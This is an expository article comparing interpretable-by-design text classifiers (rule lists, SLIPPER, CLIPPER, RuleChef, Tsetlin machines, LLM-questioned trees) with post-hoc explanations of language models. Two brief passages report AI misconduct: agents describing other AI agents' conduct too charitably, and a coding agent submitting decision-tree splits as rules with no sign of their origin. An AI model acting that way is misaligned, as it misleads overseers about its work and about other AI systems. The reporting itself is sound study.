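# Readable text classifiers and after-the-fact explanations of language models

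## Two ways to explain how a text gets its label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed set. Junk-mail filters are a familiar example, but newspapers can also use classifiers to file articles under sections, and libraries can use them to attach subject keywords. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, a survey from the start of the 2000s, defines the task formally. It assumes an unknown function that correctly decides whether each document belongs in each category, and defines the classifier as a second function that should agree with the first as often as possible. The correct decision is the one an expert would make, but experts disagree. Sebastiani's example is a news story about Clinton at Dizzy Gillespie's funeral, which could go under politics, jazz, both or neither.

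Many classifiers are now language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict words. An engineer can add a small output layer that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each label, or can put the message in a prompt and ask for a label. Either way, the model converts the message into a long series of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce, say, a 97% probability of spam. An engineer with access to the model can print every step and still not know why the message got its label, because the individual numbers, often billions of them, have no readable meaning. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, attribute this opacity to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the volume of training data and the complexity of the architecture.

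There are two ways to explain how a text gets its label. One is to use an interpretable-by-design classifier, where people can read the actual decision procedure. The other is to label the text with an opaque model and then use a separate step to produce an explanation, called a post-hoc explanation.

### One message, three explanations

Take an invented sample of 100 messages, 40 of them spam and 60 ordinary. A small decision tree sorts them by testing for three words:

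```
contains "free"?
  yes: contains "meeting"?
         yes -> ordinary   ( 5 messages:  0 spam,  5 ordinary)
         no  -> spam       (31 messages: 30 spam,  1 ordinary)
  no:  contains "click"?
         yes -> spam       (10 messages:  8 spam,  2 ordinary)
         no  -> ordinary   (54 messages:  2 spam, 52 ordinary)
```

The tree labels 95 of the 100 correctly, 38 spam and 57 ordinary. (That figure flatters the tree if somebody built it from these same messages. Sebastiani insists that test documents play no part in building the classifier.)

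One of the messages reads, "You have won a free cruise! Click here to claim your cabin before Friday." The explanation is the path the message takes through the tree. The message contains "free" and does not contain "meeting", so the tree labels it spam.

Now suppose a language model also labels the same message as spam, with a probability of 0.97. A separate program deletes one word at a time, reruns the model and records how far the probability falls. The probability drops to 0.58 without "click" and to 0.90 without "won", and deleting any other word hardly changes it. The program then highlights "click" strongly and "won" faintly.

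For the third explanation, someone shows the model its own label and asks for a reason. The model generates a short paragraph stating that the message announces a prize the recipient never competed for, urges action before a deadline, and does not name a sender.

The tree is interpretable by design, while the highlights and the paragraph are post-hoc explanations. All three are local explanations, since each covers one decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. The whole tree is its own global explanation, but a language model has no built-in equivalent. Of the 24 methods that Palikhe and colleagues tabulate, 16 are purely local.

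Chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model generates before its answer, does not fit neatly into either route. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies it alongside highlights and free-text explanations. Chain-of-thought is not an after-the-fact explanation, because it comes before the label and may influence it. Palikhe and colleagues classify it as "prompt-time" for that reason. It also does not make the model interpretable by design, since the written steps may not include everything that produced the label.

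### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

According to the highlights, the label depends mostly on the word "click", which the paragraph never mentions. Most people would still find the paragraph more satisfying, because it gives the reasons they would give themselves.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, want researchers to strictly separate faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. They give the example of a system in which one component makes the decision and a second, trained on explanations people wrote, produces the text. This can make the text plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful, because the second component improves by sounding like a person with good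 reasons, and nothing in its training ties it to the first. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had made the same complaint about a system that described a game-playing program's strategy in words learned from human players.

Suppose the language model labeled the cruise message as spam because it contained the word "click", which appeared often in the spam it was trained on. The explanation about prizes and deadlines is then plausible but unfaithful. An office manager who believes it will expect the filter to pass a colleague's "click here for the minutes", but the filter may well block it. The stakes can be much higher. Jacovi and Goldberg describe what they think may be the worst case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

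Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. Ratings measure plausibility instead. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would reveal nothing about what the model relied on.

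Highlights from real methods can also be wrong. One of the models in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) was a logistic regression that predicted from hospital admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. It adds up a weight for each word, so its true reasons can be read directly. The paper compared the model's true top words for one patient with those from LIME and SHAP, two popular post-hoc methods that estimate each word's contribution from outside the model. SHAP recovered nearly all of the true top words, but LIME recovered only two. A reader who saw only the LIME chart could not have known this, though a single record and a simple model are weak evidence of how often LIME fails.

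An explanation can also fail in the reverse way, by being faithful but useless. A tree grown on a huge mail archive might have 20 tests on every path, most of them like "the weight of 'regards' is at most 0.031". The path for the cruise message would show exactly what the program did, but it would have poor readability, which is how easily and correctly the intended reader can follow and apply an explanation. The whole tree would be even harder to read, because 20 yes-or-no tests on every path produce 2²⁰ leaves, a little over a million.

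Lipton uses this difference between the length of a path and the size of a tree to distinguish two senses of simulatability, since a person might be able to work through one prediction but not take in the whole model. He concludes that rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, and that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The usual remedy is to cap the tree's depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does to keep its standard decision trees simulatable.

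Lipton applies "simulatability" to models. For comparing the two routes, it is more useful to apply the term to explanations, where it means how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation. Anyone with the small tree can work out that it will label "Free parking at the meeting" as ordinary. The paragraph about prizes and deadlines is just as easy to read, but a reader can't tell from it how the model will label that message.

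Even so, the tree's explanation is not faithful by definition. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that designers should prefer inherently interpretable models, partly because their explanations are more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying. They cite attention as a caution. Attention is a set of weights inside many language models, and researchers took it for a built-in record of which words mattered until later experiments cast doubt on that. A tree of word tests is fairly easy to verify because anyone can run the code. Verification is harder when a node holds a question like "does the message promise money?", because a person or a model has to answer it.

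They also doubt that it is sensible to demand strict faithfulness from post-hoc methods. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and critics can always find such an input. They would prefer to measure how faithful a method is. This could show that a method is faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable for one region of inputs but not for another.

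An explanation can be faithful even when the label is wrong. Two spam messages in the sample contain neither "free" nor "click", so the tree labels them as ordinary, and the path it followed explains the mistake.

### Rules, lists, sets and trees

The same classifier can take several written forms, some easier to read than others. All of them consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "contains 'free'". An if-then rule pairs one or more predicates with a label, and it fires when all its predicates are true. A decision tree arranges predicates in branches, and each answer determines which predicate comes next, until the text reaches a leaf with a label.

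A decision list puts rules in order and stops at the first match. The tree above becomes:

1. If the message contains "free" and "meeting", it is ordinary.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "free", it is spam.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "click", it is spam.
4. Otherwise, it is ordinary.

Rivest (1987) introduced this form in *Learning Decision Lists*. He defines a list as a series of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), where each f is a test, each v is a label, and the last test is always true. An input x gets the label paired with the first test that is true of x. Rivest suggests reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions that come early. Line 1 is such an exception to line 2, because a text containing "free" is labeled spam unless it also mentions a meeting.

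Because the lines are ordered, a later line cannot be understood on its own. Line 3 looks like a rule about "click", but it applies only to messages without "free", because lines 1 and 2 have dealt with the others. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives a medical example in which a rule about weight and age seems to predict diabetes, but also requires that the patient has not matched two earlier rules about lung cancer and depression. Listing the earlier rules that did not match can also produce more conditions than the label needs. For "Click to confirm your order", a full account of line 3 would say that the message does not contain both "free" and "meeting", does not contain "free", and contains "click". The last two facts are enough. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) counts a model as not interpretable if the justification it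 supplies for some input can be arbitrarily larger than a minimal sufficient set of facts.

A decision set drops the order, and each rule stands alone:

- If the message contains "free" and not "meeting", it is spam.
- If it contains "click" and not "free", it is spam.
- Any message that matches no rule is ordinary.

These are the two paths of the tree that end in spam, plus a default. No message can match both rules here, but rules in a decision set can overlap. If we added a rule that messages with "meeting" are ordinary, "Click here to join the meeting" would match two rules with different labels. A decision set therefore needs a way to break ties as well as a default. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave unmatched cases the most common label and settled ties in favour of the rule with the best F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right when it applies with how much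 of its class it matches. One or the other of these procedures decided between 14% and 22% of cases across their datasets, so a reader who looked only at the rules would miss a fair amount of the model's behaviour.

The three versions give identical labels on every possible message. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that trees, lists and sets can all express the same classifiers if the rules can be as long as necessary. When rule length is limited, lists can express more than trees. Rivest proved that lists with at most k tests per rule can express every classifier that trees of depth k can, as well as some that those trees can't.

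### Where readable text classifiers began

People wrote the early classifiers by hand. According to Sebastiani, the most popular approach in working systems until the late 1980s was for an engineer and a subject expert to write a logical rule for each category. The best-known example was Construe, which Carnegie Group built for the Reuters news agency. A typical rule files a story under Wheat if it contains "wheat" and "farm", or "bushels" and "export", or "wheat" and "winter" but not "soft", or one of a few other combinations.

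Construe's builders reported a score of 0.90 on a set of Reuters stories, at a setting where 90% of the labels it assigned were correct and it found 90% of the correct labels. The best learned classifiers of the late 1990s scored lower. Sebastiani is wary of the comparison because nobody had tested another classifier on the same stories, which may have been a favourable selection. The main drawback of hand-written rules was the labour. The engineer and the expert had to revise the rules whenever the categories changed, and start again for each new subject.

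From the early 1990s researchers turned to programs that learn a classifier from documents people have already labelled, which is easier than writing down what makes a document belong. Many of these programs were probabilistic and drew criticism for being hard to interpret. Sebastiani presents learned rules and decision trees as the methods that escape the objection. Each internal node of such a tree carries a single word, and the branches test that word's weight in the document. In the simplest scheme the weight is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not, as in the spam tree above. The standard alternative, tf-idf, favours words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere:

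weight = (occurrences in the document) × log(number of training documents ÷ number that contain the word)

In the sample, 36 of the 100 messages contain "free", so one occurrence has a weight of ln(100/36), about 1.02. If only two messages contain "cruise", one occurrence has a weight of ln(100/2), about 3.91. Programs often rescale these values to between 0 and 1.

Researchers still build classifiers of this type. One of the models that Naylor and colleagues trained on the hospital notes consists of 50 rules, each comparing the tf-idf weight of a word or short phrase with a threshold. They describe such models as easy for a person to understand. That seems right for any one rule but somewhat overstated for the 50 together, because the prediction depends on all of them and doctors don't reason in terms of tf-idf weights.

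Someone who wants labels with reasons can build a classifier from rules or a tree, or explain an opaque model that already exists. Either way, the people who use the result must be able to read it, and somebody must check that it matches what the program does. Only then is it possible to choose sensibly between the two approaches on accuracy, cost and use.

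## Learning rules and trees that ordinary code can run

If a few lines of code can run every test in a classifier, it can sort new messages without calling a language model. The difficulty is finding tests that sort messages well and that a reader can understand.

### What word tests leave out

The spam tree tests whether a word is present, which a reader can check by eye. Tests on tf-idf weights are harder to check, partly because the weights are usually rescaled. The standard rescaling, as Sebastiani gives it, divides each weight by the square root of the sum of the document's squared weights. In the sample, "free" has a raw weight of 1.02 and "cruise" 3.91. In a message that consists only of the word "free", the rescaled weight of "free" is 1. In the message "free cruise", it is 1.02 ÷ √(1.02² + 3.91²), or about 0.25. A rule that fires when the weight of "free" is above 0.3 would match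 the first message but not the second, although "free" occurs once in each. To see why, a reader has to know how rare "cruise" was in the training messages.

Both kinds of test ignore word order. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, prepared medical notes for a word-based learner by lowercasing them, keeping only runs of letters and dropping repeated words. A rule could then test whether a note mentioned creatinine, a substance doctors measure in blood to judge kidney function, but not how much of it the laboratory found. Rules also can't tell which words a "not" applies to. "You have won, this is not a joke" and "This is a joke, you have not won" contain the same words, so no rule over word sets can give them different labels.

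A test for the phrase "not won" would separate them. Sebastiani reports that experiments with phrases instead of words gave mixed results, and cites an explanation by David Lewis. There are more phrases than words, many of them mean nearly the same thing, and each occurs in fewer documents, so a learner has little evidence about any one of them. Paraphrase causes a similar problem for single words. A message that offers a cruise "at no cost" does not contain "free", and a program trained on few such messages has little evidence connecting the two.

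### SLIPPER adds up weighted rules

William Cohen's RIPPER, from 1995, builds a rule by adding one test at a time, then prunes the tests that don't improve the rule. It removes the examples the rule covers and looks for another rule among the rest. Tree learners are also greedy. They pick the test that best separates the labels, split the examples on it, and repeat inside each branch.

SLIPPER, which Cohen published with Yoram Singer in 1999, searches for each rule much as RIPPER does but never discards an example. Instead, it uses a method called boosting, which gives every training message a weight and, after each rule, shifts weight towards the messages that the rules so far handle badly.

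Kumar and colleagues set out the formulas. Suppose there are n training messages, and let yᵢ be +1 if message i is spam and −1 if it is ordinary. Its importance is D(i), and all the importances add up to 1. For any rule, p is the total importance of the spam it matches and q is the total importance of the ordinary messages it matches. The weight of the rule is

α = ½ ln((p + ε) ÷ (q + ε)), where ε = 1 ÷ (2n)

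The small number ε prevents a division by zero when a rule matches no ordinary messages. After accepting a rule, the program updates every message that the rule matches,

D(i) ← D(i) × e^(−yᵢα)

and rescales all the importances so that they add up to 1 again. To label a new message x, it starts from a default score b and adds the weights of the rules that match:

F(x) = b + the sum of α over all rules that match x

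A positive total means spam.

In the sample of 100 messages, ε is 0.005. The loop starts with a default rule that matches everything. Each message has an importance of 0.01, so p is 0.40 and q is 0.60, and

b = ½ ln(0.405 ÷ 0.605) ≈ −0.20

With no other rules, the program would label all 100 messages ordinary and get 60 right. Since this default is wrong about all the spam, the program multiplies the importance of each spam message by 1.22 and of each ordinary one by 0.82. After rescaling, the 40 spam messages account for 49.9% of the total importance and the 60 ordinary ones for 50.1%, so the next rule gains nothing by predicting the larger class.

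The search for that rule tries, roughly, to make √p − √q as large as possible. "Contains 'free'" matches 30 spam and 6 ordinary messages and reaches 0.388. Suppose that adding a test for "your" leaves 24 spam and 3 ordinary messages. The longer rule loses six spam messages but halves the mistakes, and √p − √q creeps up to 0.389, so the search prefers it. Now p is about 0.299 and q about 0.025, which gives

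α = ½ ln(0.304 ÷ 0.030) ≈ 1.16

The cruise message contains both words. Its score is 1.16 − 0.20 = +0.96, so the program labels it spam.

The program then divides the importance of the 24 matched spam messages by about 3.2 and multiplies that of the 3 matched ordinary ones by the same number, before rescaling. Suppose the next candidate, "contains 'prize'", matches 8 of the 16 spam messages that the first rule missed, and 2 ordinary messages that the first rule didn't match. The program rejects this candidate, even though it matches mostly spam, because a new rule has to score higher than the default, which pushes every message toward "ordinary". Ordinary messages now hold 65% of the importance, so the default's √p − √q is √0.654 − √0.346, or 0.221, while the candidate's is 0.203. The program strengthens the default instead, from −0.20 to −0.52, and the score of the cruise message falls to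 +0.64.

The resulting classifier reads differently from a decision list. Every accepted rule pushes towards spam, and only the default pushes towards ordinary. A spam label therefore comes with a list of matching rules and their weights, but the only explanation for an ordinary label is that too little matched. The weights need careful reading because they reflect the reweighted sample. A weight of 1.16 corresponds to odds of about ten to one in that sample, but in the original sample the rule is right 24 times for every 3 times it is wrong, or eight to one.

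### CLIPPER has a language model write each rule

Some people already use language models to write classifiers that don't need a language model to run. Kumar and colleagues mention that researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with AI agents to design simple text patterns for sorting messages in a hacking investigation. The agents could have labelled the messages directly, but METR found that they tended to describe other AI agents' conduct too charitably.

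CLIPPER, which Kumar and colleagues released in October 2026, automates this sort of work. William Cohen, who wrote RIPPER and co-wrote SLIPPER, is a co-author. CLIPPER keeps SLIPPER's loop and replaces only the search for the next rule. In each round, the program draws up to 100 training examples, favouring the important ones, and puts them in a prompt with their labels. A language model then writes one rule as a Python function. The program runs this function on the whole training set, computes p, q and α as before, and accepts or rejects the rule. At prediction time, only the saved functions run.

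For text, the functions can use regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. An invented rule in the same form might look like this:

```
def covers(x):
    return re.search(r"\b(won|winner|prize)\b.{0,40}\bclaim\b",
                     x["text"], re.I) is not None
```

In this notation, `\b` marks the edge of a word, `|` means "or", `.{0,40}` allows up to 40 characters of anything, and `re.I` ignores capitalization. The rule matches the cruise message because "claim" comes 30 characters after "won". This one line covers several wordings and takes word order into account, but it also matches "You have not won anything, so there is nothing to claim". Someone could add an exception for "not", but the pattern is already hard to read for someone who doesn't program.

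Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, on two spam datasets and three sets of review sentences labelled positive or negative. They compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, which treated each text as a set of words, and with a decision tree over tf-idf weights. The table gives the percentage of test texts that each classifier got wrong after training on 750 examples.

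| Dataset | SLIPPER | Tree | CLIPPER, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 3.7 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| YouTube spam | 34.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 29.1 | 19.2 |
| IMDb reviews | 34.7 | 37.2 | 24.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 28.8 | 27.4 | 19.6 |
| Average | 26.0 | 21.3 | 14.8 |

In another version, CLIPPER was given the same word sets as SLIPPER, and the prompt told the model to use only the kinds of test that SLIPPER can use. The average error was 16.4%, against 26.0% for SLIPPER. Access to the raw text removed only another 1.6 points, so most of the improvement came from choosing better words. Kumar and colleagues credit the model's background knowledge. The model presumably associates "dreadful" with bad reviews even if the word appears only once in the training data. One reservation is that the program did not enforce the prompt's limit on the kinds of test.

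The YouTube result also distorts the average. SLIPPER's error there rose from 22.5% with 200 examples to 34.0% with 750, and the tree did better than CLIPPER. Without YouTube, SLIPPER's average error is about 24% and CLIPPER's on raw text is about 16%, which is still a large gap. But CLIPPER misclassifies between a fifth and a quarter of the sentences in the review datasets.

All five datasets have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of 1,138 economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended. At 750 examples, CLIPPER got 6.9% wrong on raw text and SLIPPER got 8.4% wrong. Given only word sets, CLIPPER got 9.0% wrong, slightly worse than SLIPPER, although it had been well ahead at 50 examples. One new dataset with 285 test abstracts is too little to tell whether the model's memory of the older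 datasets explains part of the gap on those datasets or whether economics abstracts suit SLIPPER.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested the background-knowledge explanation directly, but on tables of data such as census records rather than on text. They replaced the names of the datasets, columns, categories and classes with arbitrary codes. Average error over eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, though it fell on two of them. The names evidently help a little, but this is at best indirect evidence about text, where the words are the whole input.

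SLIPPER overtook CLIPPER with more training data on one harder text task, matching a patient's note to one of 55 medical calculators. With 220 training notes, CLIPPER chose correctly 23.9% of the time and SLIPPER 18.6%. With 3,302 notes, SLIPPER reached 30.9% and CLIPPER 28.5%, though both were still too inaccurate to be much use.

On the tables, asking the model for the whole classifier in a single prompt worked less well than the loop, and the gap widened with more data. At 1,200 training examples, the single-prompt version got 24.8% wrong, against 22.4% for the loop. The set-up may have exaggerated this gap, because the single function had to pass the acceptance test as a whole, and if it failed, only the default was left. Boosting mattered less. When Kumar and colleagues had the model write rules one at a time but removed the covered examples after each rule, as RIPPER does, the error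 was 22.5%. If that holds for text too, it would help readers, because a classifier of this kind has no weights to add up and gives a message the positive label if any rule matches.

### RuleChef revises rules from their mistakes

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) also has a language model write rules, mostly regular expressions, but improves them by revision instead of boosting. The model first writes rules from a task description and some labelled examples. The program discards patterns that don't compile or that match almost any text. It then runs the remaining rules, groups their errors by type, and gives the model the counts and some examples from each group. The model can then edit, add or delete rules. The program keeps a change only if it doesn't lower F1 on examples set aside for this purpose, or if it raises precision, the share of matches that are correct.

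That last check matters a good deal. Kovács and colleagues tested RuleChef on finding personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Rules from a single round of writing scored an F1 of 74.2 out of 100 on items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, but only 7.4 on names, places and other items that depend on meaning. Revision without the check raised the score on meaning-dependent items to 38.2 but lowered the score on regular items to 63.2. Revision with the check raised both scores, to 44.4 and 83.5 respectively. These are single runs, but repeated runs of selected configurations varied by only about 3 points, far too little to explain the rise from 7.4. The results also agree with the CLIPPER finding that a model writes better rules when they are tested during the writing process.

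When rules conflict, RuleChef picks the one with the higher priority and breaks ties by precision on the set-aside examples. Raw precision would favour a rule that was right two times out of two over one that was right 95 times out of 100, so RuleChef uses a cautious lower estimate. At the usual 95% confidence level, that estimate would be 0.34 for the first rule and 0.89 for the second.

People can also correct a rule by describing what is wrong with it. A rule for quantities was matching case numbers such as 1432/03, so Kovács and colleagues wrote one sentence telling the model never to match that pattern. They also corrected two other rules with one sentence each. The repair took 92 seconds and two calls to the model. F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6, which is still a poor score, and the other two corrected categories gained 3.4 and 0.6 points. One category that they had not corrected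 lost 2.7 points, which could be noise or a side effect. Retraining a neural network would not give comparable control over one specific mistake.

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with RuleChef on BANKING77, a collection of questions from bank customers. The task, taken from RuleChef's own evaluation, was to sort questions into five intents, such as card arrival and exchange rate. Both systems used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and CLIPPER had a tool that let the model check how many examples a draft rule covered. After training on 200 questions, CLIPPER got 8.0% of the test questions wrong and RuleChef 39.7%. CLIPPER did better in all 50 runs. Without the tool, its error was 11.0%.

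Kumar and colleagues ran this comparison on their own method, CLIPPER, although they used RuleChef's script and settings unchanged. The result also depends on how unlabelled questions are handled. RuleChef's rules matched only about half of the test questions, and Kumar and colleagues gave the rest the most common intent. RuleChef is designed for precision and can leave questions unlabelled for someone else to handle. In the RuleChef paper's own test, which used a different language model, 126 rules matched 62.5% of the questions with a precision of 97.6%. That may suit a bank that can pass the remaining questions to its staff, but on this evidence CLIPPER would be better for a bank that needs a label for every question.

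### Tsetlin machines let rules vote

A Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, learns rules called clauses. Each clause requires some words to be present and others to be absent, as in "free" and not "meeting". Some clauses count in favour of a class and others count against it:

score of a class = matching clauses in favour − matching clauses against

The classifier picks the class with the highest score. If a message matches three clauses for spam and one against it, spam scores 2.

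The machine keeps a counter for every possible test in every clause, and a clause includes a test when that test's counter is in the upper half of its range. When a clause in favour of spam matches a spam message, the machine usually raises the counters of tests that the message passes and occasionally lowers those of tests it fails. When the clause wrongly matches an ordinary message, the machine raises the counters of unused tests that the message fails. Suppose the clause consists only of "free" and matches "Free parking at the meeting". The message fails the test for the absence of "meeting", so that test's counter rises. Once the counter passes the midpoint, the clause becomes "free" and not "meeting", which is the same exception that the spam tree makes.

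Clauses match exact words, so paraphrase is a problem here too. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o during training to get round this. GPT-4o lists reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as "positive due to plot", and writes 200 short texts for each reason. A simplified Tsetlin machine, whose clauses cannot require a word to be absent, learns which words go with each reason. The program adds those words to real texts that seem to fit the reason, and a standard Tsetlin machine learns from the enlarged word sets.

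Accuracy on short film reviews rose from 75.6% to 85.2%, compared with 94.0% for BERT, an older language model that is still a common benchmark. On news topics, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 93.1%, compared with 94.8% for BERT. Gao and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier papers, so small differences don't mean much.

The added words make the explanations odd, though. The review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending" gains "plot", "twist" and "engaging", among others, and the clause that justifies its positive label tests for "plot" and "twist", which the review does not contain. A medical example is more worrying. "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" gains the words "immune" and "suppression", which satisfy a clause that requires both, so the program labels the sentence as immune evasion. Gao and colleagues present this as a corrected mistake. The new label may match the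 dataset's, but the clause ignores the word "no", and a doctor who read the sentence would probably object. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out negated words limits the method's ability to handle negation.

### What a reader can check

All of these systems label a message using only the rules that match it, so a user can list those rules and recompute the score by hand. Before changing a rule, the user can run the old and new versions on archived messages and see every label that would change.

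The computer ignores the names and comments that a language model attaches to its rules, so they can be incomplete without affecting the predictions. One CLIPPER rule for predicting high income from census data has a comment that mentions education, marriage and working hours but omits the code's requirement that the person be at least 30. The comment is plausible, but a reader needs the code for the complete explanation.

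The code doesn't show where a rule came from either. To compare with CLIPPER, Kumar and colleagues gave the whole learning task to general-purpose coding agents, intending them to work out rules from the examples. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model downloaded existing machine-learning software. In at least one of these runs, it trained a decision tree and copied out the splits as if-then rules. The program it submitted was readable but contained no sign that the rules came from a decision tree.

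Length can also make rules hard to follow. CLIPPER's rule sets for tables were usually short, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, but one had 74. Kumar and colleagues also had CLIPPER write Python rules that extract values such as age or weight from medical notes. A typical rule took 12 lines, and a typical full set for a single value took about 80, which programmers could follow but most doctors could not.

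Even a short regular expression can defeat its reader. RuleChef learned this one for case numbers:

```
(?:no\.?\s*)(\d{4,6}/\d{2,4})
```

The pattern looks for "no" or "no.", followed by optional spaces, four to six digits, a slash, and two to four more digits. On the set-aside examples, 86% of its matches were correct. A lawyer could learn more from the list of matches than from the pattern. The lawyer could read a plain-language test, such as "does this passage cite a case number?", but ordinary code could not apply it.

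## Trees, rulebooks and concept lists whose questions a language model answers

If a language model applies the tests in a tree, rule set or checklist, a designer can write them in everyday English and keep the readable structure. For example, an office manager can read that a spam filter checks whether a message pressures the reader to click or pay, and can object if that seems the wrong test.

However, every answer comes from an opaque model. Suppose the model answers yes to this question about the cruise message. The manager can see that the answer sent the message to the spam folder, but not which words led to the answer or whether the model applies the word "press" as the manager would. The explanation looks just as clear when the answer is wrong or changes on a second run. The trees, rulebooks and weighted concept lists below all have this limitation.

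### ACT revises a question until it separates the labels

The Agentic Classification Tree, or ACT, grows a tree in much the same way as CART, a standard tree learner from 1984. CART tries every available test and keeps the one whose two groups are least mixed. It measures the mixture with Gini impurity:

Gini = 1 − (share of spam)² − (share of ordinary messages)²

A group's impurity is the chance that two messages drawn at random from it have different labels, when the first is put back before the second is drawn. A group with only one label has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two labels has an impurity of 0.5. The program scores a test by averaging the impurity of the two groups the test creates, weighting each by its size.

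CART can try every word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible question. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) always starts by asking whether the text belongs to "the positive class", then has a language model improve the question. The model has no definition of that class at first, so its initial answers are close to guesswork.

In the sample of 100 messages, 40 are spam, so the impurity before any split is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. If the model answers yes to the neutral question for 22 spam and 30 ordinary messages, splitting on that answer lowers the impurity only to 0.479.

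ACT then treats "yes" as a prediction of spam and "no" as a prediction of an ordinary message, and separates the right predictions from the wrong ones within each group. A language model receives up to 50 of each and describes what distinguishes them. Further calls turn this description and the impurity score into a criticism of the question, then into an editing instruction, and then into a new question. An existing tool, TextGrad, handles the last two steps.

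Suppose the first revision is "Does the message offer the reader something?" The model answers yes for 20 spam and 10 ordinary messages, and the impurity falls to 0.419. The 10 ordinary messages turn out to be colleagues offering lifts and spare tickets. The 20 spam messages that got a "no" threaten to close an account or demand an overdue fee. The feedback points out that spam usually wants a click or a payment, while the friendly offers want neither. The next revision is "Does it press the reader to click or pay?", and now the model answers yes for 36 spam and 6 ordinary messages:

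- yes group: 1 − (36/42)² − (6/42)² ≈ 0.245
- no group: 1 − (4/58)² − (54/58)² ≈ 0.128
- weighted average: 0.42 × 0.245 + 0.58 × 0.128 ≈ 0.177

The table compares the three questions with the word test at the top of the earlier spam tree.

| Test | Yes: spam / ordinary | No: spam / ordinary | Weighted Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it belong to the positive class? | 22 / 30 | 18 / 30 | 0.479 |
| Does it offer the reader something? | 20 / 10 | 20 / 50 | 0.419 |
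| Contains "free" | 30 / 6 | 10 / 54 | 0.269 |
| Does it press the reader to click or pay? | 36 / 6 | 4 / 54 | 0.177 |

After a fixed number of revisions, usually 10 or 20, ACT keeps the question that had the lowest impurity on the training texts, even if it was an early one. It then starts again with the neutral question in each group. A branch ends when nearly all its texts share a label, when too few texts remain, or when the tree reaches its depth limit. Each leaf predicts the most common label among its training texts. If the next question in the yes group is "Does the message refer to an earlier exchange with the reader?", and it picks out five of the six ordinary messages and no spam, the two questions together label 95 of the 100 messages correctly, the same number as the three-word tree.

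Grari and colleagues hide the task from the model so that its questions come from the training data and not from prior knowledge. This can only partly succeed, because the model that writes the feedback sees real examples with their labels and will recognise, for example, a description of tuberculosis. Grari and colleagues also found that the model made better use of feedback about right and wrong answers than of a direct comparison between branches, but that treating "yes" as the positive class made it harder to get questions about what is absent from a text.

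The paper's own worked example shows a smaller drop in impurity than the invented one. The task was to distinguish patients with tuberculosis from an equal number with allergic sinusitis, so the impurity started at 0.5. The neutral question lowered it to 0.495. A question about severe symptoms "such as coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever" lowered it to 0.470, and "Does this example show evidence of coughing up blood?" lowered it to 0.468. A test that divided the patients into equal halves, one 63% tuberculosis and the other 63% sinusitis, would score about the same. The last question is very easy to understand, but it separates the two groups only weakly, so the tree needs several such questions to be accurate.

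ACT also limits how complicated a question can become. Its instructions allow at most two uses of "and" or "or" and ban vague words such as "might". The main experiments used trees of two to four levels, with questions that averaged between 78 and 155 characters. On the spam emails, the three-level trees used an average of 1.14 questions per email, so at least 86% of emails were labelled after one question. The explanations for these emails are short, but each label depends on a single answer from the language model, and nobody can inspect how the model reached it.

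### An earlier tree chose from a list of questions

*GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier tree of this kind, built to predict which start-up founders would succeed. It starts with a description of the task. A language model summarises what successful founders have in common, in batches of 250 profiles, and another call merges the summaries. The model then proposes up to three questions for each field in the profiles, and the program keeps the one with the lowest weighted Gini impurity. Unlike ACT, GPTree doesn't use misrouted examples to rewrite a question.

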